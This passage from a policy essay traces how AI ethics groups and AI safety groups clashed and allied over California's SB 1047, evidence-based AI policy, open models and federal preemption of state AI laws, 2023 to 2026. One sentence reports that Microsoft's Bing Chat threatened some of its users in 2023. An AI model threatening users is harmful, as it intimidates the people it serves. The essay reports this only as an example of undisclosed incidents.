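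Teri Olle, the group's director, saw the rest of the bill in the same terms. She told Lovely that the question was "Who decides?" and that the people then making the important choices about AI could fit in a minivan. In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support for Accountability* (2024), she blamed the veto on the technology industry's money and regretted a lost chance to give the public access to the technology. People can find this argument persuasive without believing in extinction risk. In March 2023, Gebru and her co-authors had objected to the concentration of power over AI.

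The final bill only set up a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, drawn from groups that included universities, labour organisations, ethicists and consumer advocates. The consortium would have reported to the legislature by January 2026. This section would have taken effect only if a budget funded it, so CalCompute might never have been built. The bill gave ethicists a part in this planning, but it guaranteed safety experts a seat on the board that approved the regulations. Some ethicists might not have wanted the computer, since "Stochastic Parrots" had criticised the environmental impact of training large models.

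Lofgren and Mozilla supported CalCompute while opposing the bill, so Economic Security California Action might have met less resistance if it had proposed the cluster separately. It gained the safety groups' campaigners by joining with them, but lost CalCompute when Newsom vetoed the bill.

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* traces the demand for SB 1047's whistleblower protections partly to 2021, when Google employees protested after the company had removed Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the two leaders of its Ethical AI team. But the protections would not have covered Gebru's own dispute with Google. They applied to employees who told state officials that a developer was breaking the bill's rules or that a model threatened critical harm, and her dispute was over "Stochastic Parrots", which made neither claim. A separate, broader clause required developers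 to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports that they had broken "any other law", which would include laws against discrimination.

SB 1047 included part of what Encode had asked Congress for in October 2023. It provided for independent evaluators, in the form of auditors, but not for licences or bias tests. Gandhi responded that other bills should handle the rest. At the end of the campaign, Encode also brought in more than a hundred members of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union.

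Accountable Tech (2024) collected more than 7,300 signatures on a petition asking Newsom to sign the bill, and sent over 550 emails and nearly 100 calls to his office. Before the Assembly's vote, it had encouraged residents to call their representatives. Nicole Gill called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". In October 2023 she had cited an article arguing that AI's present matters more than its imagined future, but now she was defending a law about that future. In her statement on the veto, she said that AI was already threatening democracy, civil rights and the environment, that it might cause other catastrophic harms, and that companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves in either case. She had not changed her view of present harms, and she supported SB 1047 because it would have placed binding duties on companies that had none.

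According to the sponsors' press release, which appears in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, the coalition also included several unions, the National Organization for Women, the Latino Community Foundation, more than 70 academic researchers and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies. The list includes no AI ethics institute. The sponsors also claimed that 77% of California's voters supported the bill. Alexander cites a more reliable poll, whose wording both sides helped write, in which 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

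### Individual AI ethics researchers

These were advocacy groups, so their support is little evidence of what AI ethics researchers thought. A brief search found no public position on SB 1047 from Gebru, Bender, Hanna or Whittaker. The search may have missed a podcast or post, or they may not have commented because the bill addressed none of their main concerns. The lack of a known position isn't evidence that they agreed with Lofgren, even though she cited Bender, or that they supported the sponsors.

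An employer's letter or a footnote is not enough to establish a researcher's view. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face signed as organisations, so Margaret Mitchell's connection with Hugging Face does not show that she shared its objections. Raji had signed a statement at the Bletchley summit supporting independent testing and legal liability for developers, both of which SB 1047 contained. Her signature is at least as consistent with support for the bill as with opposition, but she signed the statement before the bill existed.

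### Whether to form a popular front

Newsom's main stated reason for his veto was that the bill covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. Lofgren praised him in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024) and said that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data". Martin Casado of a16z made the same demand in an article after the veto.

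SB 1047 was a narrow bill on frontier models. After it failed, Rob Wiblin, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, which is close to the effective altruism movement, asked on X whether people worried about existential risk should now join a "popular front". Left-wing parties in the 1930s used that name for their alliances against fascism. Wiblin imagined one large bill that would contain SB 1047 and add rules to satisfy unions, actors, and people concerned with disinformation, AI ethics and current safety.

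Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute, had opposed the bill and begged AI safety researchers not to follow Wiblin's suggestion. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he called it an "unholy alliance with the unions and the misinformation crusaders". He thought that AI safety researchers generally favored technology and had seen the importance of AI before most people, and that they would waste this reputation by joining people who simply disliked technology. He observed that some supporters of SB 1047 did not even believe in catastrophic risk.

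Ball also worried about what the new partners would ask for. Unions and ethics groups tend to favour rules on particular uses of AI, such as compulsory impact assessments for "high-stakes" decisions. Ball argued that officials stretch such terms until they cover most of the economy. He cited American policy on "critical infrastructure", which includes casinos and ballparks, and warned that businesses would have to file paperwork whenever they tried something new with a computer. He suggested instead splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, transparency and whistleblowers, and seeking agreement on each.

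Ball was right that safety groups would have to support impact assessments, which he disliked, to form an alliance with ethics groups. Such assessments were close to what AlgorithmWatch had wanted from the EU and what Haven had wanted from the Senate, so ethics groups would have little reason to join without that support. But he also took the demand for such rules as a sign of hostility to technology, which doesn't follow. Someone can want an employer to check its hiring software for racial bias and still be glad that the software exists.

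Alexander replied in his post about the fight that a year earlier he would have told Ball not to worry, because the left would never accept an alliance with people like him. SB 1047 had changed his mind. Critics had long accused safety campaigners of being stooges for the technology companies, exaggerating the dangers of AI to advertise it. He had dismissed this as an insult, but now wondered whether the critics had sincerely believed it and had kept away because of it. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the safety groups' bill. Now that safety campaigners had shown they would fight those companies, he thought they might at least qualify as "potential allies of convenience".

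SB 1047 gives safety groups a fair reply to the charge that talk of extinction helps AI companies escape regulation, because they had used a fear of catastrophe to write binding rules and most of the largest companies had fought them. But the evidence is mixed. Elon Musk supported the bill, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety advised Musk's company xAI. Anthropic came to favour the bill after the legislature had weakened it. The companies also behaved as Hanna and Bender had predicted. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement in 2023, and a year later their companies opposed a law that would have made them test for much smaller disasters. An ethicist could conclude that the safety groups were sincere and that she had been right to think the executives' warnings were empty.

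Alexander's evidence that the left had noticed is weaker. He quotes two socialist magazines, *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs*. The *Jacobin* passage, which presents the conflict over AI as "capitalism versus humanity", is by Lovely, who is an effective altruist, as Alexander admits. It also appears to come from Lovely's cover story of January 2024, a month before Wiener introduced SB 1047. If so, the fight over the bill can't have prompted it. Nathan Robinson, the editor of *Current Affairs*, had changed his opinion for a different reason. He used to think most claims about AI were hype, but then he used the tools and found them powerful. Neither man is an AI ethics researcher. Gill would have been a better example, since her organisation had attacked the industry over present harms and then collected signatures for the bill, but Alexander doesn't mention her.

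Alexander was more convincing about Ball's offer of compromise. He said the sponsors had already weakened SB 1047, but the companies ignored the concessions and kept saying it would destroy the industry. He wanted Ball to name the opponents who would have accepted a slightly weaker bill. Until Ball did, Alexander saw no reason to turn down the socialists, and he recommended siding with whoever offered the better deal.

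Neither Ball nor Alexander asked whether AI ethics researchers wanted an alliance. In his omnibus bill, Wiblin listed "AI ethics" as one of several concerns that safety campaigners might add to their own bill. This was the junior position that Bristow and colleagues' sources had complained about. The fight had also made the safety community more selective about its allies. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said on a Lawfare podcast after the veto that SB 1047 had become a "litmus test", and that people who did not support it could not expect a warm welcome in that community. An ethicist who shared Mozilla's worries about open models would have failed that test. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was closer to Ball's smaller pieces than to Wiblin's omnibus.

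## Warnings that calls for evidence and realism would be used to block regulation, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, while California's legislature was debating SB 1047, Chuck Schumer and three other senators published a roadmap for AI policy. They based it on the nine Insight Forums of the previous autumn, where Haven and others had asked for binding rules. The senators called for $32 billion in public spending on AI research and development, and left a long list of possible laws for Senate committees to consider.

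Kak and Myers West, AI Now's co-executive directors, responded that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic". They argued that lawmakers already had ample evidence and ideas when the forums began, and that a "closed door industry-dominated process" then absorbed the momentum for a law. The senators finished their list with little time left to pass anything on it.

A company loses little from this kind of delay. It can attend every meeting, agree that AI needs oversight and offer its own proposals while consultation continues without a law. Kak and West were describing an effect, so they didn't have to prove intent, the weakest part of Gebru's charge against the executives. But Kak and West's claim assumes that Congress could otherwise have passed something, which is doubtful because it had failed for years to pass a general privacy law that members of both parties said they wanted.

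Kak and West wanted to require companies to show that a product was safe before releasing it, which is close to what Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute had asked for in October 2023. Kak and West also feared that the $32 billion would flow back to the companies that own AI's infrastructure. They didn't blame extinction talk for the delay. Only one of the nine forums had been about doomsday, and the other eight hadn't produced a law either. Kak was still warning Congress a year later, when she told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that "this is an industry that has fooled us once," according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

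### What companies gain from the word "open"

In a November 2024 *Nature* article, "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters", Meredith Whittaker, West and the researcher David Gray Widder argued that large companies use claims about openness to shape regulation in their favour. The word "open" has a good reputation because of open-source software, which anyone can inspect, change and share. An AI company can benefit from that reputation by publishing a model's weights while keeping the training data secret. If lawmakers then exempt "open" AI from a rule, the company remains as powerful as before, because few others can afford the computing power, data and labour to build a rival model.

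*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) makes the related argument that definitions of openness are tools of governance because they affect regulation and liability. It separately treats "infrastructural power", which is control over what a company releases, when, and on what conditions.

The definition of open-source AI matters under the EU AI Act, which exempts developers of free and open-source models from some technical documentation requirements unless the model has systemic risk. A developer therefore gains if regulators count its model as open. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released its first definition for AI in October 2024. As Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) describe it, developers must share their code, their parameters and information about their data, but not the data itself. A model can therefore qualify even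 if nobody outside the company can search its training text for private medical records.

Widder, Whittaker and West were equally suspicious of companies that call open models dangerous, since restricting open models would remove some of those companies' competitors. They also accepted that open models allow some outside scrutiny, which was one of Mozilla's reasons for defending open models against SB 1047. They don't refute Mozilla's argument, but they show that publishing a model does little by itself to spread power. A legislature could respect both arguments by basing any exemption on what a developer has published, including its data, rather than on whether the developer calls the model open.

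### Casado's case for waiting

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm a16z, made the most explicit request for evidence in a December 2024 Fortune article, *a16z partner Martin Casado*, which asked lawmakers to base AI policy on evidence, "not existential angst" (Casado, 2024). He notes that every computer system is already subject to policies that governments have developed over decades. He thinks new rules make sense only where a technology brings "marginal risk", meaning a new class of risk that calls for a fundamental change in policy. His example is the internet worm, which left countries that relied heavily on computers more exposed than their rivals and forced the United States to rethink its defences.

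Casado thought nobody had shown that AI did anything comparable, and that discussion of its marginal risks still consisted of research questions and hypotheticals. He wanted lawmakers to keep the existing rules until somebody understood those risks. He suggested that aggressive investment in AI might be the best policy for human welfare.

He supported this with two warnings that had not come true. People had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet companies had since run far more powerful models for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". People had also predicted that deepfakes would distort the 2024 presidential election, and he knew of no meaningful example. The first point is now out of date because AI has become better at hacking. The second concerns a single election and doesn't address other harms, such as deepfake pornography.

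Casado's article also contains a version of the distraction argument. He complains that AI policy has become a proxy battle in which everybody airs their anxieties, from extinction to jobs and copyright, and that the noise can drown out legitimate concern about excessive regulation. In Andreessen's earlier version, panic drew attention away from crime and China.

He claims the support of a "highly respected collection of organized experts". He doesn't name them, but he probably means the seventeen researchers who published "A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy" that year. They included Arvind Narayanan, who had signed the April 2023 brief on the EU AI Act; Alondra Nelson, who had signed the FAccT statement; and the computer scientist Dawn Song.

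Song and Casado had discussed regulation at a conference a few days before his article appeared. Fortune (2024) reports that she also disliked the rushed, ad hoc bills then before legislatures. But her proposal included more transparency about how companies design and develop AI, and better monitoring of harms after release. In his article, Casado repeated the researchers' condition for regulating but left out both of these measures, which would help to meet it.

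Casado's case is a clearer example of co-optation than Andreessen's essay, because Casado invoked researchers' authority, while Andreessen may have arrived at his view alone. It is still an imperfect example, because the seventeen researchers had written that highly committal policies should meet a high evidentiary standard, and Casado represented them fairly on that point.

Casado still held this position in January 2026, when he and two colleagues argued in the a16z podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?* that policymakers should regulate harmful uses of AI, not its development, until they better understood the marginal risks. France, Germany and Italy had defended a similar distinction in 2023, when they tried to remove binding duties on developers from the AI Act.

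### How a high bar can keep evidence from appearing

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Casado alongside Lofgren and Newsom. Krueger had signed both the FAccT statement and the April brief in 2023. He and his co-authors agree that policy needs evidence, but they argue that lawmakers who demand too much of it before acting make it harder to collect.

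Part of the problem is that companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed this but never published a report on the decisions that led to it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A developer can easily train a language model not to insult an ethnic group, but subtler prejudices survive in the words and ideas the model associates with that group. And a good record can precede a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded.

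Casper and colleagues add that the people who produce the evidence often work for technology companies or take money from them. Much of their support for this comes from AI ethics. They cite a study by Abeba Birhane and others of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019, in which system performance was a far more common value than users' rights or ethical principles. Casper and colleagues also give an example of their own, the seventeen researchers' proposal, which had not disclosed that five of its authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had commercial affiliations. The seventeen later added a note saying that some affiliations were unlisted, but didn't specify them. A legislator would want to know about a conflict of interest, even though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

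They compare the demand for evidence with what they call the "Deny and Delay Playbook" of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print three unlabelled quotations and invite readers to guess the sources. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from the letter in which Lofgren and her colleagues asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.

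The comparison is unfair to Lofgren, even though the quotations sound alike. By 1965 scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the industry was denying it. Lofgren was correctly pointing out that hardly anyone had found evidence of mass casualties from AI. The comparison better fits Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre who also appears in the paper. He dismissed action on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem", although AI ethics researchers had documented such discrimination for years. An ethicist who welcomed Lofgren's demand for evidence of extinction risk had reason to worry when Helberg applied the same demand to discrimination.

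Casper and colleagues try to resolve the dispute by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They argue that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive limits but is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, third-party risk assessments, whistleblower protections and incident reports.

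On this view, Lofgren's doubts about the evidence might have justified removing SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but they were no reason to reject its requirement to report safety incidents.

### An example: reporting wrongful refusals

Suppose a state uses a company's software to decide which benefit claims look fraudulent. In one year, the software checks 10,000 claims and wrongly stops 300. In neighbouring counties, caseworkers check 10,000 similar claims by hand and wrongly stop 200, a figure the state publishes. The software therefore wrongly stops 100 more claims per 10,000.

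Nobody outside the company can work this out, because the company keeps its error log private and only three of the 300 claimants reach a newspaper. A legislator who insists on published evidence will compare three errors by the software with 200 by people and conclude that the software is much more reliable. She will see no need for a new rule, and the log will stay private.

A duty to report every wrongful refusal would give her the correct comparison within a year. It might also reveal that most of the 300 claimants belonged to one ethnic group. If the software had wrongly stopped only 100 claims, the reports would have given her a good reason to leave the software alone. Someone who wants policy to follow the evidence should support the duty without knowing which result to expect.

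Casado's definition covers only new kinds of risk, which is a problem because most of the harms that AI ethicists study are old injustices that software makes more common or harder to appeal. The definition would exclude nearly all of them, however much evidence anyone collected. Casado could still object, for example, that wrongful refusals don't count because caseworkers made them long before AI.

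The example also shows gaps in the proposal by Casper and colleagues. They call their measures "risk-agnostic", but they would require frontier developers to report incidents and would exempt a company selling a simple fraud detector. Lawmakers also have to define what counts as an incident. SB 1047 required reports only of incidents that raised the risk of catastrophe, so the state would have learned nothing from them about benefits.

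If a company has to report only the errors it knows about, it may decide not to look for any. Casper and colleagues recognise that firms already have this incentive, and quote legal advice that warns engineers against describing dangers in writing in case a court sees what they wrote. They therefore also want developers to assess risks and monitor systems after release. If a catastrophe has never happened, even honest companies can report only near misses, which may not persuade someone who wants proof.

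In February 2025, few governments had adopted such rules. Of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues compared, only the EU had enacted incident reporting, and Brazil had proposed it. The United States had fully met one of the paper's 15 goals, a government institute to study AI.

### The uses of "AI as Normal Technology"

The work of Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor is a useful test of whether industry adopts any sceptical argument it can find. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published their long essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which rejects the idea of an imminent superintelligence and compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. The title would suit an investor who wanted to call fears of AI exaggerated.

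Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations would appeal less to accelerationists. They want governments to build "resilience", society's capacity to limit and recover from harm, through measures that would help whether or not their view of AI is right. These include transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of adverse events, whistleblower protections and legal protection for researchers. A paper by Casper and colleagues had quoted them among those who demanded more evidence about AI risk, but they cite the same paper in support of policies for gathering evidence.

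They do oppose licences for developers and bans on open models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread, so such limits would become harder to enforce and require harsher measures as costs fell. The limits would also, they say, leave society dependent on a few models, whose flaws would then affect everybody. And they think a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many scholars opposed SB 1047 for this reason.

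An opponent of regulation could quote some passages of the essay without distorting them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that it may be a mistake to label whole areas such as hiring or benefits "high-risk", as the EU does, because tasks within each differ so much. They also warn against holding model developers responsible for uses they cannot foresee, although both had signed the April 2023 brief. They add that none of their examples "are arguments against regulation".

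The clearest use of the essay in Congress was in favour of regulation. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, a former White House science official, titled part of his June 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee "AI is a Normal Technology that Needs Normal Regulation". *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2025) cites Narayanan and Kapoor to argue that familiar problems have familiar remedies. His model is the regulation of railways, in which Congress outlawed discriminatory freight prices in 1887 and made railway companies give up their coal holdings in 1906. He asked Congress to enforce existing laws on AI, let the states continue to legislate, and pass new laws where it found gaps. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzanali later applied the same reasoning to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which control about two-thirds of the cloud computing market. He suggested treating them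 like utilities and breaking them up if necessary.

A non-exhaustive search found no officials or investors who had cited the essay against regulation. Kevin Frazier, the law professor who had called SB 1047 a litmus test, would have been a likely candidate. In September 2025 he told a House subcommittee that states should not regulate the development of frontier models. But *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (Frazier, 2025) cites "Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development", an article by the investment firm a16z. Opponents of regulation have less need to cite sceptical academics when an investment firm publishes the argument itself.

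Narayanan and Kapoor have replied to misreadings, but not to any misuse by industry. In a guide on their newsletter, which they had renamed AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that their point was not "nothing to see here, move along". They expect AI's effects on society to be profound and hard to predict. They said "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that it did not convey their disagreement with believers in superintelligence.

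In May 2026 they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI dangerous enough to justify stopping companies from selling some products. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they again preferred resilience, such as better defences for hospitals and power grids and stricter screening of orders for synthetic biology. They noted that people on both sides of the superintelligence debate want transparency, audits and protection for safety researchers, but the federal government had taken no concrete action on any of these. They saw a sober view of AI as a reason to legislate soon, warning that if the government kept neglecting such measures, it would be forced into more drastic ones that worked less well.

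### AlgorithmWatch's opposite diagnosis

AlgorithmWatch, the German group that had signed the April 2023 brief, published a different account of the industry's tactics in April 2026. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins in December 1953, when American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the findings on smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, the group's head of journalism, notes that Meta and YouTube were still using this tactic in a recent trial over addictive design.

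He thinks AI executives are using a new tactic. They advertise a future harm so large that present ones look trivial, then claim that only they can control it, instead of doubting the evidence of present harm. He says even the nuclear industry always played down its risks. He compares the pause letter with Elon Musk's promotion in 2013 of the hyperloop, an untested system of passenger capsules, which he says Musk used to derail plans for high-speed rail in California. His main political example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the extinction warning, and moments later praised the voluntary rules AI companies had agreed to in the United States.

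Someone who accepts this diagnosis has little to fear from agreeing with Andreessen about extinction. If big AI companies get their influence from the belief that they guard something terrible, anyone who weakens that belief helps the companies' critics, whatever the motive. Casper and colleagues' diagnosis suggests the opposite approach, because if the industry resists regulation mainly by demanding proof, an ethicist who says that nobody has proved the extreme risks strengthens a demand that Helberg has already made about discrimination.

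Accelerationists describe the industry much as Kayser-Bril does. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, on a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", and reports that Vice President JD Vance suspected that AI companies asking for regulation were trying to crush future competitors. But a16z extends the suspicion to advocacy groups in *The Precautionary Empire*, saying they often help to entrench incumbents while speaking "the language of public protection". That description could easily include AlgorithmWatch. Sharing an argument with accelerationists was also riskier by 2025 than in 2023, because some of them were now in government and could use it to stop a law.

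The main problem for Kayser-Bril's argument that extinction talk protected AI companies is how the companies behaved. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks, though by this argument they should have welcomed it as a harmless substitute for rules on their present business. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also changed his public position. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts the 2023 Senate hearing where he "implored" lawmakers to regulate AI with one in 2025 where he said that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

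Kayser-Bril could answer that the warnings only had to work for a while. On this account, they won the executives influence in 2023, when politicians might otherwise have concentrated on discrimination, and the companies dropped them once legislators took them seriously enough to write bills. Altman's reversal is consistent with this. But if the warnings led to bills that the companies then had to defeat, "most successful" seems too generous.

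The laws themselves provide little evidence for his view. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk and signed bills on present harms, the opposite of what we would expect if talk of extinction had distracted him from those harms. France, Germany and Italy opposed the AI Act's rules for developers without invoking extinction.

Fear of catastrophe gave opponents of regulation an argument against state laws. Frazier told the House subcommittee that AI had made it easier to create biological weapons, and that national security threats on this scale put frontier models under exclusive federal authority. He asked Congress to exercise that authority, but it had not yet passed a law on frontier models to replace the state laws he objected to.

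## Joint opposition to a federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the budget bill. DAIR, whose founder had joked a year earlier about going all in on AI safety, signed a letter against the ban. Other signatories included Encode, the youth movement that had sponsored SB 1047, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for rules on advanced AI.

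### What the ban would have cancelled

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The US Constitution puts federal law above state law, so Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, or forbid them from exceeding its standard. It can also stop states from regulating something without regulating it itself, as the House planned to do for AI.

The wording of the clause explains why such different groups opposed it. States and cities could not have enforced any law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" automated decision systems, AI systems or AI models, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate Opposing Ban*. Automated decision systems include the software that screens job applicants, tenants and people claiming benefits, which AI ethics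 groups had spent years trying to regulate. "AI models" included the frontier models that worried safety groups.

The ethics groups had more existing laws to lose. Colorado had passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado, Washington and Virginia required testing or accuracy standards for facial recognition. New York City's Local Law 144 required employers to have their hiring software audited for bias. The two main state measures on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were still bills in May 2025, so safety groups were mostly defending the states' freedom to pass such laws. Six months later, California had enacted SB 53, and Rep. Doris Matsui (2025) cited both it and Local Law 144 in a letter against preemption.

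Supporters of the ban wanted to avoid a "patchwork" of state laws. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a collection of endorsements, the conservative group Americans for Prosperity warned that a patchwork would crush start-ups, and another supporter cited the race with China. The worry is reasonable for rules on how companies build models, because a developer trains one model for the whole country. It is weaker for rules on hiring software, since employers already have to follow different employment laws in different states. In either case, it supports replacing fifty sets of rules with a single set, which the House did not offer.

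### The budget bill and the 99 to 1 vote

Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organised the letter that DAIR signed, and sent it to House leaders on 19 May. More than 140 organisations signed it, according to Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*. The letter, reprinted as the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), deals mostly with harms already documented, such as chatbots that held sexual conversations with children, biased health care decisions, and deepfake pornography.

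The signatories then put the concerns of both camps in one sentence, writing that Congress's failure to act left Americans vulnerable to existing threats "such as discrimination" and everyone exposed to "the unpredictable safety risks posed by this nascent industry". A later sentence lists dangers ranging from unfair rents and civil rights violations to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The signatories didn't say which of these dangers was worse or deserved more attention. They also left out extinction and superintelligence, so DAIR could sign without accepting the scenarios it had ridiculed.

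They exaggerated when they wrote that a company whose algorithm caused foreseeable harm would be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public", because federal civil rights and consumer protection laws would still have applied to it. They argued more convincingly that regulators would find it harder to enforce general laws if states could no longer require companies to explain how their AI systems worked.

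The House still passed the bill three days after the letter. Senate Republicans then had to fit the ban into budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass by simple majority but allows senators to challenge provisions that have little to do with the budget. They did this by making federal broadband money conditional on a state accepting the moratorium. On 25 June, nearly the same organisations sent a second letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), in which they called the condition "budgetary blackmail" and wrote that no version of the moratorium would be acceptable. The same day, the Federation of American Scientists (2025) argued in its own statement that the measure threatened public trust in AI.

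The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition of more than 240 organisations, sent senators a separate letter in June with more than 50 other groups, including the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). No AI safety group signed. The signatories wrote about false arrests, biased tenant screening and software that had cut off disabled people's benefits. They noted that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by facial recognition were Black.

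The signatories admitted that they did not agree on what states should do, writing that many state AI bills "continue to be debated, including by signatories to this letter". A group could therefore dislike Colorado's law, or think it too weak, and still want Colorado to be allowed to have it. The Leadership Conference and EPIC had also signed the Demand Progress letter in May, so they were willing to sign alongside safety groups. A separate letter let them make the case about race and disability in detail.

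On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

### What the coalition can take credit for

Opponents of the moratorium needed 51 votes to remove it by amendment. Democrats and the independents who caucused with them held 47 seats, so at least four Republicans had to join them. Greenpeace, the Service Employees International Union and DAIR were unlikely to persuade many Republican senators.

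Republican senators had more reason to listen to members of their own party. Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the Senate to drop the ban, and attorneys general from both parties objected to it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter ban with Ted Cruz, its main backer in the Senate, but then abandoned the deal and joined a Democrat in moving to strike the whole provision. Once the ban was clearly going to lose, its supporters gained nothing by voting for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The margin of the vote is therefore a poor guide to how many senators had opposed the ban a week earlier.

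The order of events also suggests that the letters were not enough to stop the ban. Most of the coalition had already signed when the House passed it. Republican state officials objected more forcefully while the Senate was considering it. A later letter from Demand Progress cited a PBS report on the vote, headlined "Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states".

The coalition probably helped in less visible ways. It gave Democrats no reason to think that civil rights groups, unions or safety campaigners would accept a compromise. The signatories also named the Republican attorneys general of Texas and Alabama among the officials who might lose the power to enforce their states' laws. Musicians may have had the most influence. The American Federation of Musicians signed the letters, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects performers from unauthorised AI copies of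 their voices. If anyone in the coalition influenced Blackburn, it was more likely Nashville musicians than researchers or safety campaigners.

### The defence bill and the executive order

After the vote, Demand Progress kept the coalition together with a July letter to the White House, in which the signatories again declared themselves "united in opposition" to preemption (Demand Progress, 2025). By 19 November, Republican lawmakers were again promoting preemption language (Quinlan, 2025), which they hoped to put in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill that Congress almost always passes. That month, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes.

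Demand Progress sent Congress another letter the same day, signed by more than 250 organisations (Demand Progress, *250+ Orgs to Congress*, 2025). Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) repeats most of the organisations' May letter, including the sentence on discrimination and unpredictable safety risks. The AI Now Institute signed this time, as did the safety group Alliance for Secure AI and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The California Attorney General wrote to congressional leaders separately, arguing that preemption would undermine the federal system.

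Whistleblower organisations sent their own letter on 2 December, published as Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). They explained how preemption would affect employees who discover something dangerous. Most states protect workers from dismissal for reporting breaches of state law or public policy. If Congress cancelled a state's AI laws, workers would keep this protection, but the AI laws whose breach they could report would have no force. SB 53 also protects AI developers' employees who report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law, and preemption would end that protection.

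The whistleblower groups mentioned transparency in hiring and housing decisions, but they gave more space to chemical and biological weapons and the loss of control over AI than Demand Progress had. Individual signers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on controlling advanced AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns. No AI ethics institute signed. The groups wanted Congress to pass a federal law protecting AI whistleblowers, but said they would oppose any deal that offered it in exchange for preemption of state AI laws.

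Congress left preemption out of the defence bill text it released on 7 December. Demand Progress later attributed this to a revolt by "state legislators, attorneys general, and the public". It did not claim that its own letter was decisive.

Trump then issued an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. The order could direct federal agencies but not repeal state laws, so the administration still needed Congress. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would require support from both parties even with all three branches of the federal government involved. In 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override state laws and let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal regulations in a "sandbox". ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the plan "Mad Max for the AI industry" (MacKenzie, *White House Proposes Framework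 to Preempt State AI Laws*).

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

The next attempt was harder to oppose because a Democrat was helping to write it and it contained rules that safety groups wanted. In May 2026 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had helped defeat the moratorium, was negotiating with Jay Obernolte, the leading House Republican on preemption. In a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), nearly 50 organisations asked her on 21 May to leave the talks. Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed it alongside Demand Progress, the teachers' union AFT and many children's safety groups.

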